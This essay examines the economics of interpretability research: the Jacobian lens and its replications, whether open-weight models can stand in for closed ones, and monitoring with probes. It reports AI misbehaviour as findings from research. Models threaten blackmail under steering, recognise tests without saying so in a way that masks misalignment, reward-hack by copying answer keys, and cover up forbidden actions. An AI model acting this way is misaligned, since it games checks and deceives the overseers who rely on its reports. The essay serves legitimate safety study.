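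The lens assigns a direction in activation space to each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions were strongly active at a time, and that together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They call this small part of the activations the *J-space*.

The J-space had far more influence on what Claude reported than its size would suggest. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6 to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They then swapped Claude's choice for another item using one part at a time, with both parts scaled to the same strength. The new item reached Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with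 the outside part.

The J-space also carried steps in Claude's reasoning. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it normally answers 8. "Spider" appears in the lens, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that when the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

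Gurnee and colleagues conclude that language models have a small set of representations they can report and reason with flexibly, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this structure to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of how information becomes available to conscious thought, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Editing the J-space gave only partial control over the model's answers. One test swapped a concept such as France for China and checked whether answers about capitals, languages and so on changed to match. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that they did in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

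The conclusion is about language models in general, but Anthropic's evidence came from Claude. Only tests on other developers' models could show whether it holds generally.

### A replication before publication

Anthropic showed drafts to outside experts and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One of the experts was Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda and two scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 25 texts instead of 1,000 because the J-lens had worked better than both older lenses with as few as 10 texts in Anthropic's tests.

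| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B, as Nanda describes it |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Comparing layers by CKA | Similar bands of layers, less clean |
| Finding the English concept behind a foreign-language prompt | Replicated |
| Finding the correct spelling of a misspelled word | Replicated |
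| Finding a concept that a passage evokes but does not name | Low scores, but judged a success |
| Changing the middle step of a two-step factual question | Weak effect, with a simpler explanation |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The simpler explanation for the two-step test is that related concepts may have related directions. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are close enough, swapping France for another country also pushes the answer away from Paris, even if the model never used France as a step. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Swapping the middle step worked better in Claude's middle layers, as we would expect if the model reasons in two steps. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to show the difference.

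Nanda considers the core claims replicated and finds the overall evidence persuasive. The results on Qwen look more mixed. They support the claim that the lens can find concepts a model has not written down, but they provide much less evidence about reasoning, where the experiments were weak or failed. Qwen is a less capable model, the team had to write new test questions, and Nanda says experimenter error may explain the two failures. Anthropic also chose its commentators, and Nanda already expected models to have some kind of working memory.

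Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one meaning "what does this mean". In a new finding, the team saw these tokens appear in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse. When the researchers steered against them, Qwen recognised the joke or the rhyme less often. The result is preliminary, but the team obtained it on a model with a different vocabulary, before the original paper was public.

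### What copying cost

For each text, fitting the lens requires one backward pass through the model per number in the last layer's list. That list has 5,120 numbers in Qwen 3.6 27B, so 25 texts take 128,000 passes and 1,000 texts take 5.12 million. Using 1,000 texts is still practical with a more powerful set-up. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted such a lens to the same model in about three hours, and they needed at most three Nvidia B200 chips for any of their work.

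Nanda's team also tried Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. Four texts took about an hour on eight H200 chips, which would cost about $32 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though the team did not check it closely.

The replication also took little human labour. A coding agent given the paper did a fairly good job of it, although Nanda recommends checking such work carefully. Anthropic has not said what the original research cost, so we can't calculate the cost of imitation as a share of it, as the managers in Levin and colleagues' study did for manufacturing. The share must be very small, though, because the original paper had 16 authors.

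Nanda wants to replicate the lens on Gemini and use it to audit that model. Nanda expects it to be moderately useful for suggesting why a model misbehaved, but also to produce many false positives. Gemini is a closed model and Google competes with Anthropic, so this is an almost pure case of the spillover in the worked example.

### From July to November 2026

Anthropic released its code and test prompts with the paper. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosted a demonstration on open-weight models. Users can download *jacobian lens*, a set of lenses already fitted using Anthropic's code, under a licence that permits almost any reuse.

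Others began fitting lenses within days. *J-Space*, dated 13 July, describes a small reproduction on Google's Gemma 3 4B. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *jspace-lenses*, an independent replication, provides lenses for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each based on 1,000 texts. In *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, another researcher fitted lenses to 24 of the model's checkpoints, which was possible only because Olmo's developer publishes them.

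The largest of these collections, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, comes from Blank's Hugging Face account and covers eight open-weight models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. It also includes a tool for Qwen 3.6 27B that can show phrases such as "ice cream", which the original lens can't show because it works with single tokens.

The R-lens in that collection is an improved version of Anthropic's method. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* explains that errors build up as the gradient calculation runs backwards through many layers. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some quantities, such as the divisor each layer uses to rescale its activations, as constants during the backward pass. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged and adds negligible computation.

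In one example, the model reads a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated. The R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens does not show it until layer 14. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but it did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size. Anthropic had found the J-lens noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. The R-lens results suggest that some of this noise came from the J-lens, since early layers in other models contain readable concepts.

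Anthropic adopted the change in October. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the *J++ lens*, which combines the R-lens's backward pass with a new way of averaging. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor readings, and a final filter removes spurious tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Anthropic released this code too.

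Other researchers had also been working on the noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a theoretical paper from August, proposes building the lens only from the pairs of text positions with the strongest effects. By November, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) was using the J++ lens to look for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

Fitting a lens takes little effort, and many of these later users did not have to do even that. For example, *REVEAL* (2026), a study of AI agents, used already fitted lenses without refitting them on its own data.

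### Did the general claim hold up?

A tool can spread quickly even if the claim that came with it is wrong. The strongest outside support comes from Wang and Reid of Fin AI Research. They repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B and on two *looped* models, Ouro and Huginn, which run the same layers several times instead of having a long stack of different ones. They found a workspace in all three, but it worked differently in the looped models. In Ouro, an edit had to continue through every remaining loop to have an effect. Huginn never named an injected concept in 97 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in most trials of a similar test.

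*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies the lens to Mamba models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. It reports that a lens fitted to this summary could find intermediate concepts, often better than one fitted to the ordinary activations. Swapping those concepts only sometimes changed the models' answers. The lens seems to transfer to new kinds of model more easily than the causal part of Anthropic's claim does.

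Llama-3.1-8B provides a counterexample. In an experiment from *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the model decides whether to accept something. Swapping the part of its activations outside the J-space cut the acceptance rate to zero, while swapping the part inside left it at 45 to 47%, so this decision clearly did not depend on the J-space. An auditor who reads only the J-space could therefore miss what decides an answer. This is one case in a small model, and it doesn't refute Anthropic, which says that most processing happens outside the J-space.

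There is also a mathematical reason not to make too much of the J-space's small size. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across texts. Such directions can account for any share of the variation in the activations.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner working on an Intel Mac, reports the most negative result. The logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But the main test measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found the J-lens worst of the three lenses at this. They attribute this to the J-lens showing intermediate steps. The J-lens also lost at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to dismiss because the method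 is meant to capture what a model may say later. Still, the experiment did not test whether the lens finds known intermediate concepts, and GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters.

### What outsiders still can't do

The method spread completely. The general claim held only partly for other models, which have readable concepts in their middle layers but do not always use them as Claude does. None of this enabled anyone outside Anthropic to read the concepts inside Claude.

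*U-Space* (2026), a study of how uncertainty arises in language models, notes that the averaged Jacobian *J_ℓ* is specific to one checkpoint but can be reused for any task on it. Outsiders have shared lenses only for open-weight models. Even if Anthropic published *J_ℓ* for Claude, outsiders would have no activations *h_ℓ* to apply it to.

Outsiders have only the readings that Anthropic chose to publish. One comes from the blackmail test described earlier, where the J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. When Anthropic removed these and similar concepts, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had never done before. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but warns that the edit may also have stopped the model from writing such words, which would itself change what it wrote next. A rival can run the same experiment on its own model but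 can't check whether Nanda's worry is justified for Claude.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

In mid-September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, posted a paper on using sparse autoencoders to find features in language models, with experiments on small open-weight models. Anthropic published its own paper about three weeks later, with experiments on a tiny model built for research. Both teams drew on ideas that were already public, and three weeks is too short for either to have copied the other's project. The method would have become public even if Anthropic had kept its work secret.

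The method was public, but few researchers could apply it to large models until someone released the results, because training the autoencoders takes so much computation. Anthropic published its features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI followed in June with an autoencoder of 16 million features for GPT-4. That summer, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training the set took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B. *J-Space* notes that the Gemma Scope paper identifies this computation as a barrier for researchers outside large laboratories.

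Anthropic developed *circuit tracing*, a method that replaces parts of a model with more interpretable components, then graphs how features influence one another and the answer. In March 2025 Anthropic used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how the model reasons in several steps and plans rhymes. Two months later the company released a version for small open-weight models, including Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma version could use components that Google DeepMind had already trained and published, so the method reached open models partly through a competitor's work. By August, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind, had reported replications and extensions.

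| Method | Delay | Cost of using it on a new model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | About three weeks, with outsiders first | High for large models | Found in parallel |
| Circuit tracing | About two months | High, unless someone has already trained the components | From Anthropic to open models |
| Jacobian lens | None, as the replication came out with the paper | Tens of dollars for a rough version | From Anthropic to outsiders, with an improvement coming back |

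The delays are far shorter than the year or more that rivals took to learn the details of new products in Mansfield's 1985 study. This is partly because Anthropic published its methods and, in two of the three cases, helped others use them. The delays are also measured from publication rather than discovery. Dehaene and Naccache were already discussing the J-lens work with Anthropic at the end of May 2026, and Anthropic may have been using the lens for months before that.

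Ease of use seems to explain much of the difference in how many people adopted the methods. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a J-lens needs no training, and its directions are already labeled because each one corresponds to a token. When a method is this easy to apply, publishing it immediately gives other developers nearly all of its value.

Findings about what a model does have been harder to reproduce than the methods. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhyme words before writing the line, and in 2026 researchers using the J-lens found similar plans in Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the planned word "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Nanda's team could not reproduce this on Qwen. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid's best single lens scored 0.101 out of 1 at finding rhyme words, about a seventh of its score at finding corrections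 for typos. These models may not plan their rhymes, or they may plan them in a form the lens can't detect. A rival that infers from the Claude results that its own model plans ahead could therefore be wrong.

### Findings that nobody publishes

These three cases can't show how quickly knowledge about closed models spreads on average, because we can count only published findings. If Anthropic, Google or OpenAI keeps a finding to itself, outsiders can't see how long it takes to spread or whether anyone copies it. Knowledge must spread more slowly on average than it did in these cases, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

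Copying by closed developers is also hidden. When a student fits a J-lens to Llama, the result often appears on Hugging Face within weeks. If Google fits one to Gemini, outsiders will learn of it only if Google tells them, and Nanda's remark about wanting to fit one is unusual evidence. Most publicly visible copying therefore applies work on closed models to open ones, even though copying between closed developers may have the greatest commercial value.

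Failures are probably under-reported too, because someone who fits a lens and gets nonsense may blame the code and move on, while someone who gets a readable word like "spider" writes a post about it. Nanda's replication is more informative than most because it reports the experiments that failed.

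## Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Outsiders who study the inside of a language model nearly always use an open-weight one. If open models resemble closed ones closely enough, outsiders can learn how Claude or GPT-6 works without access to either, and a developer that keeps its weights secret protects much less knowledge than it might seem to. This argument applies only to general findings. A researcher can learn how chatbots represent emotions from any open model that represents them in the same way, but finding out how often Claude recognised that it was being tested last month requires measuring Claude itself.

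### What researchers do with downloaded weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how much research depends on having a model's weights. For each of eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mention the family in the title or abstract. They dropped papers that only mentioned or prompted a model. For the rest, they recorded a use only if they could quote a passage that showed it. Of about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights.

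| Use of the open-weight model | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continuing the original training on new data | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

Researchers collected 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. All of them prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The API accepted at most 512 MB of training data and reported only a few measures of training progress, such as accuracy.

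The two samples differ partly because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted open models. They did not filter the closed-model papers this way, but those papers still used almost nothing but prompting. Public knowledge of closed models' internals therefore comes mostly from their developers or from analogy with open models.

### How close are the best open models?

In overall ability, the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) compared models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was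 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months for a model released in June. These figures compare only public models, so the lag behind developers' in-house models is probably longer.

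Published interpretability findings often concern closed models that are no longer new, so a lag of a few months matters less than it might seem. Anthropic's Jacobian lens paper came out in July 2026 and mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September. Sonnet 4.5 scores 147.2 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148.2, a difference within the margin of error. Outsiders could therefore download a model of about equal ability five months before the paper appeared.

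Researchers seldom study models of that size, however. Most of the open models in the CSET sample have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and recent interpretability studies still rely heavily on Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Olmo models in this range. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB and fits on one 80 GB Nvidia H100 chip. Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 6,000 GB and need 75 such chips just to hold its weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need 19. The gap between the closed models that people use and the open models that academics study is therefore much larger than 93 days.

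Whether this gap matters depends on the phenomenon. Researchers have looked for at least three phenomena in both Claude and open models, with rather different results.

### Emotion concepts

In April 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in a way that mirrors human psychology. They used 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of 171 emotions. For each emotion *e*, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave a vector *v_e*. They then removed directions *p_k* that were prominent in unemotional text:

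*v_e* − Σ (*v_e* · *p_k*) *p_k*.

The 171 vectors differed most along a direction that matched human ratings of *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is), and second most along one that matched *arousal* (how intense and energised it is).

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on the version of Gemma 2 27B that Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

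| Correlation with human ratings | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures in the last two rows are inflated relative to Claude's, because they give the best result over all layers and two sets of stories, while Claude's come from a single layer. Even so, valence clearly carries over. The evidence for arousal is weaker. In Gemma 2 it matched human ratings only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. As with other concepts, the depth at which valence appeared varied between models. It was clearest before the middle of Gemma 4 E4B, but in Apertus it hardly appeared until after the middle.

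Valence should carry over from open-weight models to closed ones because any model that learns from enough human writing will probably pick it up. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer runs. Psychologists found in the 1950s that similar dimensions dominate people's judgements of what words mean. Keeping Claude's weights secret therefore does little to hide this structure.

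Open models provide much less support for Anthropic's more alarming finding, that steering Claude with some of the emotion vectors made it more likely to attempt blackmail and to cheat at tasks. Neither replication tried steering, and Hollowell's model had no assistant training, so that replication couldn't test the training's effects. The replications therefore support the claim that models represent emotions in this way, but they don't show that the representations influence behaviour in the same way.

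Both replications also had to fill in details that Anthropic had left out. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude because Anthropic had not released the originals, and van der Ben and colleagues reconstructed the code. These details can affect the results. When van der Ben and colleagues switched from stories written by Apertus to stories written by Gemma, the best arousal correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.45 in Apertus and from 0.21 to 0.41 in Gemma.

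### Introspection

Some behaviours might exist only in the strongest models, so studying small open ones would not reveal them. Introspection seemed to be one such behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study, tested whether Claude can notice changes to its own activations. Researchers added a steering vector for a concept, such as bread, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best.

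Later studies found the ability in much weaker models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a Llama model often detected injections, though they often named the wrong concept. In 80 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models. All those with more than a billion parameters did better than chance, and larger ones generally did better. So the strongest models seem to have more of this ability.

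Open models also helped show where the ability comes from. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared Gemma 3 27B before and after *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it detected fewer injections but never reported one that wasn't there.

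To find out which stage of post-training was responsible, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer publishes a checkpoint from each stage. They scored each checkpoint by subtracting its rate of false alarms from its rate of correct detections. After the model had learned from example replies, the score was −11.5 percentage points, worse than guessing. After *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, it was +9.8. When the researchers ran their own version of this training, the score was close to zero with the pairs shuffled and negative with the better replies alone. The improvement therefore seems to come from the comparison between replies.

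Closed developers keep their post-training secret, but an outsider doesn't need to know Anthropic's methods to study how introspection arises. The ability still appeared when the researchers removed any one type of data from the preference pairs. Open models would be poor substitutes if introspection depended on something special in Claude's post-training.

It is harder to predict how much of this ability Claude has. When the researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, correct detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. If a learned habit of refusing can hide most of the ability, two models with similar mechanisms could give very different results because their developers trained them to talk about themselves differently.

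### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 often represented a situation as a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for the same thing in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed the average difference in activations between "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator" over 16 pairs of prompts, then checked whether this direction separated real users' messages from questions taken from standard AI tests.

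It did so in every model, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This result is modest because it depends on choosing the best layer, and because test questions differ from users' messages in many other ways. The models rarely mentioned being tested. A second AI model graded their replies and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. As in Claude, the internal signal was much more common than open acknowledgement.

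Post-training also affects how both kinds of model distinguish tests from real use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of tests over the course of post-training. Heidari and colleagues found the distinction in Olmo 3 even before post-training. It became clearer once the model had learned from example replies, and the direction representing it hardly changed after that.

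To extrapolate to a frontier model, outsiders would also need to know how evaluation awareness changes with size, which is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it grew with size in models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers more than 30 open models and reports a strong link between awareness and safety behaviour, even after controlling for size. Two models of the same size may therefore react differently to tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used Kimi K2.5, the most test-aware open model in its sample. Kimi is probably a better stand-in for Claude than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

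### Weights without training data

The introspection result depended on OLMo's published checkpoints, and few open-weight models come with anything similar. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the institute's director, James Landay, objects that people who download a model without its training data can't study, for example, how that data shaped the model's cultural assumptions. He calls such releases "open distribution" rather than open models.

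Most open-weight models are released without full information about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. None of the eight model families in the CSET study had public pretraining data either.

Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data can still find a feature, remove it and see what changes, as in many of the experiments in earlier sections. Landay therefore goes too far in saying that people without the data can only observe a finished system from the outside and guess. But weights are much less useful for explaining how the feature got there. Anthropic, for example, needed its training data to confirm why Claude sometimes replied in Russian.

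Outsiders therefore face a trade-off between a model's ability and access to its training data. Olmo and Apertus come with their training data, but the versions in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much closer to the best closed models in ability, but outsiders can't trace its behaviour back to its training data.

### Who gains from research on open models?

When a result on an open model conflicts with one on a closed model, usually only the closed model's developer can find out why. This has already happened with evaluation awareness. Anthropic identified features that had become stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content, and steered the model against them. According to a speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, this made the model behave more like its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The similar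 intervention on Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, moderately increased misbehaviour. Random vectors had much smaller effects, according to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

UK AISI then repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, that vectors made from unrelated pairs of prompts, such as ones about where to put a book, changed the blackmail rate as much as the vectors being tested. If this also holds for Claude, Anthropic's steering results are weaker evidence than they look. But GLM-5 may simply be less stable under steering, or the book vectors may be a tougher comparison than random ones. Anthropic can try the book vectors on Claude, but UK AISI would need Anthropic's permission to do so.

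Closed developers can also test outsiders' discoveries on their own models, as Anthropic did when it built the R-lens into its J++ lens. They also do a good deal of research on open models. Anthropic's 2025 paper on persona vectors, directions that represent character traits such as flattery, used small Qwen and Llama models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also came partly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. About half of the open-model papers in Miller and colleagues' sample had an author at a company. Working on an open model lets a developer collaborate with fellows and academics without showing them its own weights, and lets other researchers repeat the results.

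An invented example can be used to estimate the value of being able to test a finding before using it. Suppose a study of Gemma suggests a way to make chatbots more reliable, and there is a probability *p* that it also works for Claude. Using it brings a gain *V* if it works and a loss *L* if it doesn't. If an outsider builds a product on Claude and uses the idea without being able to test it, their expected gain is *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Anthropic can test the idea at a cost *t* and use it only if it works, so its expected gain is *pV* − *t*. If *V* and *L* are both 10 and *t* is 0.5, the outsider expects 20*p* − 10 and Anthropic expects 10*p* − 0.5.

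| Chance that the finding holds for Claude | Outsider's expected gain | Anthropic's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 (does not use it) | 2.5 |

If open and closed models were nearly the same, the outsider would do as well as Anthropic, as the substitution argument predicts. Anthropic's advantage is greatest when a finding from an open model is as likely to hold in Claude as not. Findings about how steering affects blackmail are probably closer to that point than findings about how models represent valence. In these uncertain cases, Claude's weights are what Teece calls a complementary asset. Every published study of an open model gives Anthropic another idea to test on Claude, and Anthropic didn't pay for most of those studies.

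## What does a developer gain from studying its own model, and what does it keep secret?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would try to use interpretability commercially to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that put a high value on explaining decisions. He added that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability too.

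In the same essay, Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and invited academics to join the field. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, partly so that the companies could learn from each other. These aims conflict with keeping Anthropic's advantage unique, because the advantage shrinks as other companies learn from Anthropic.

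One way to reconcile them is to read the commercial plan as a threat. Amodei mainly argues that people need to understand powerful AI before it arrives, which requires good interpretability at every leading company. Suppose a research programme would cost a rival 10 and benefit it by 7. The rival won't pay for it. If the rival also expects to lose business worth 5 to Anthropic without the programme, the programme is worth 12 and the rival will pay. But the threat works only if the rival has to do its own research to catch up. If it can copy Anthropic's published tools for 2, it will do that instead, and the field will gain little new research.

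Whether there is an advantage to protect depends on what a developer can do with knowledge of its own model.

### Monitoring a model in use

A developer wants to catch users who ask its model for help with, say, a cyberattack. It could have a second language model read every conversation, but that takes a lot of computation. A probe needs much less because it uses activations that the first model has already computed. In a model the size of Qwen 3.6 27B, a simple probe needs about 5,120 multiplications to check a token, while the model needs roughly 27 billion to process it.

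Google uses probes this way in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) explains that probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones. Suppose a probe averages its scores over a whole conversation, and 20 suspicious tokens score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.2 over 100 tokens but only 0.002 over 10,000. One of the new designs in the paper uses the highest scores instead of an average. The researchers got the best accuracy for the computing cost by combining probes with a language model that also checks conversations.

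In January 2026 Anthropic described a misuse filter that also combines probes with separate classifiers. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of the version Anthropic had started from. Part of that reduction came from sending only suspicious conversations to the classifiers that use more computation, and the ratio doesn't show how much money the probes save. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs monitors on its deployed models that are based on tools for translating activations into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

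A monitor that reads activations is worth only what it adds to the monitors a developer could have without it, and some of those are good. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Anthropic that asks Claude, after each reply, whether the conversation involves a harmful request. The method doesn't require anyone to interpret activations, and it takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

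Self-assessment is less convincing when the model is misbehaving, because it relies on what the model writes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, gives an example of what probes can add. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire studied three capable open-weight models on three tests of AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. It then found a direction in activation space that accompanies this behaviour, using the difference between average activations on simple coding examples. Probes based on this direction caught some cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

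Monitoring fits the economic idea of an excludable return quite well. Only Anthropic benefits from running a probe fitted to Claude, even though Google, Anthropic and Goodfire have published methods for building probes.

### Finding faults before and after release

Diagnosis may be worth more than monitoring, although it's harder to price. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) discusses the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but it was roughly 8% after Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested. Without the experiment, Anthropic might have concluded that it had solved the problem when its tests had stopped working.

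The 8% figure is uncertain, because UK AISI's work on GLM-5 suggests that unrelated vectors can sometimes change such results as much as the intended one. Even so, it gives a developer reason to distrust a perfect score. Anthropic gained something more concrete from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which led the company to faulty training data.

Developers also need to explain what went wrong after an incident. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted. A good explanation can help a developer fix the fault, satisfy regulators and keep its customers. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the explanation, so even the developer must largely guess at the financial return.

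### Training techniques based on findings

A developer can also use knowledge of a model's internals to find better ways to train it. The Jacobian lens work led to a technique called *counterfactual reflection training*. Gurnee and colleagues had found that Claude reasons silently with representations of things it might later say. They predicted that changing what Claude would say if interrupted would also change how it reasons without interruption.

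Suppose a coding agent could fake a test result. Gurnee and colleagues interrupt it, ask it to reflect, and train it to state the ethical principles that apply, but they don't train it on what to do next. When they ran the trained model without interruptions, it behaved measurably better in such situations, and the lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity". Removing these representations largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the training worked as they had predicted and didn't just make the model more cautious in general.

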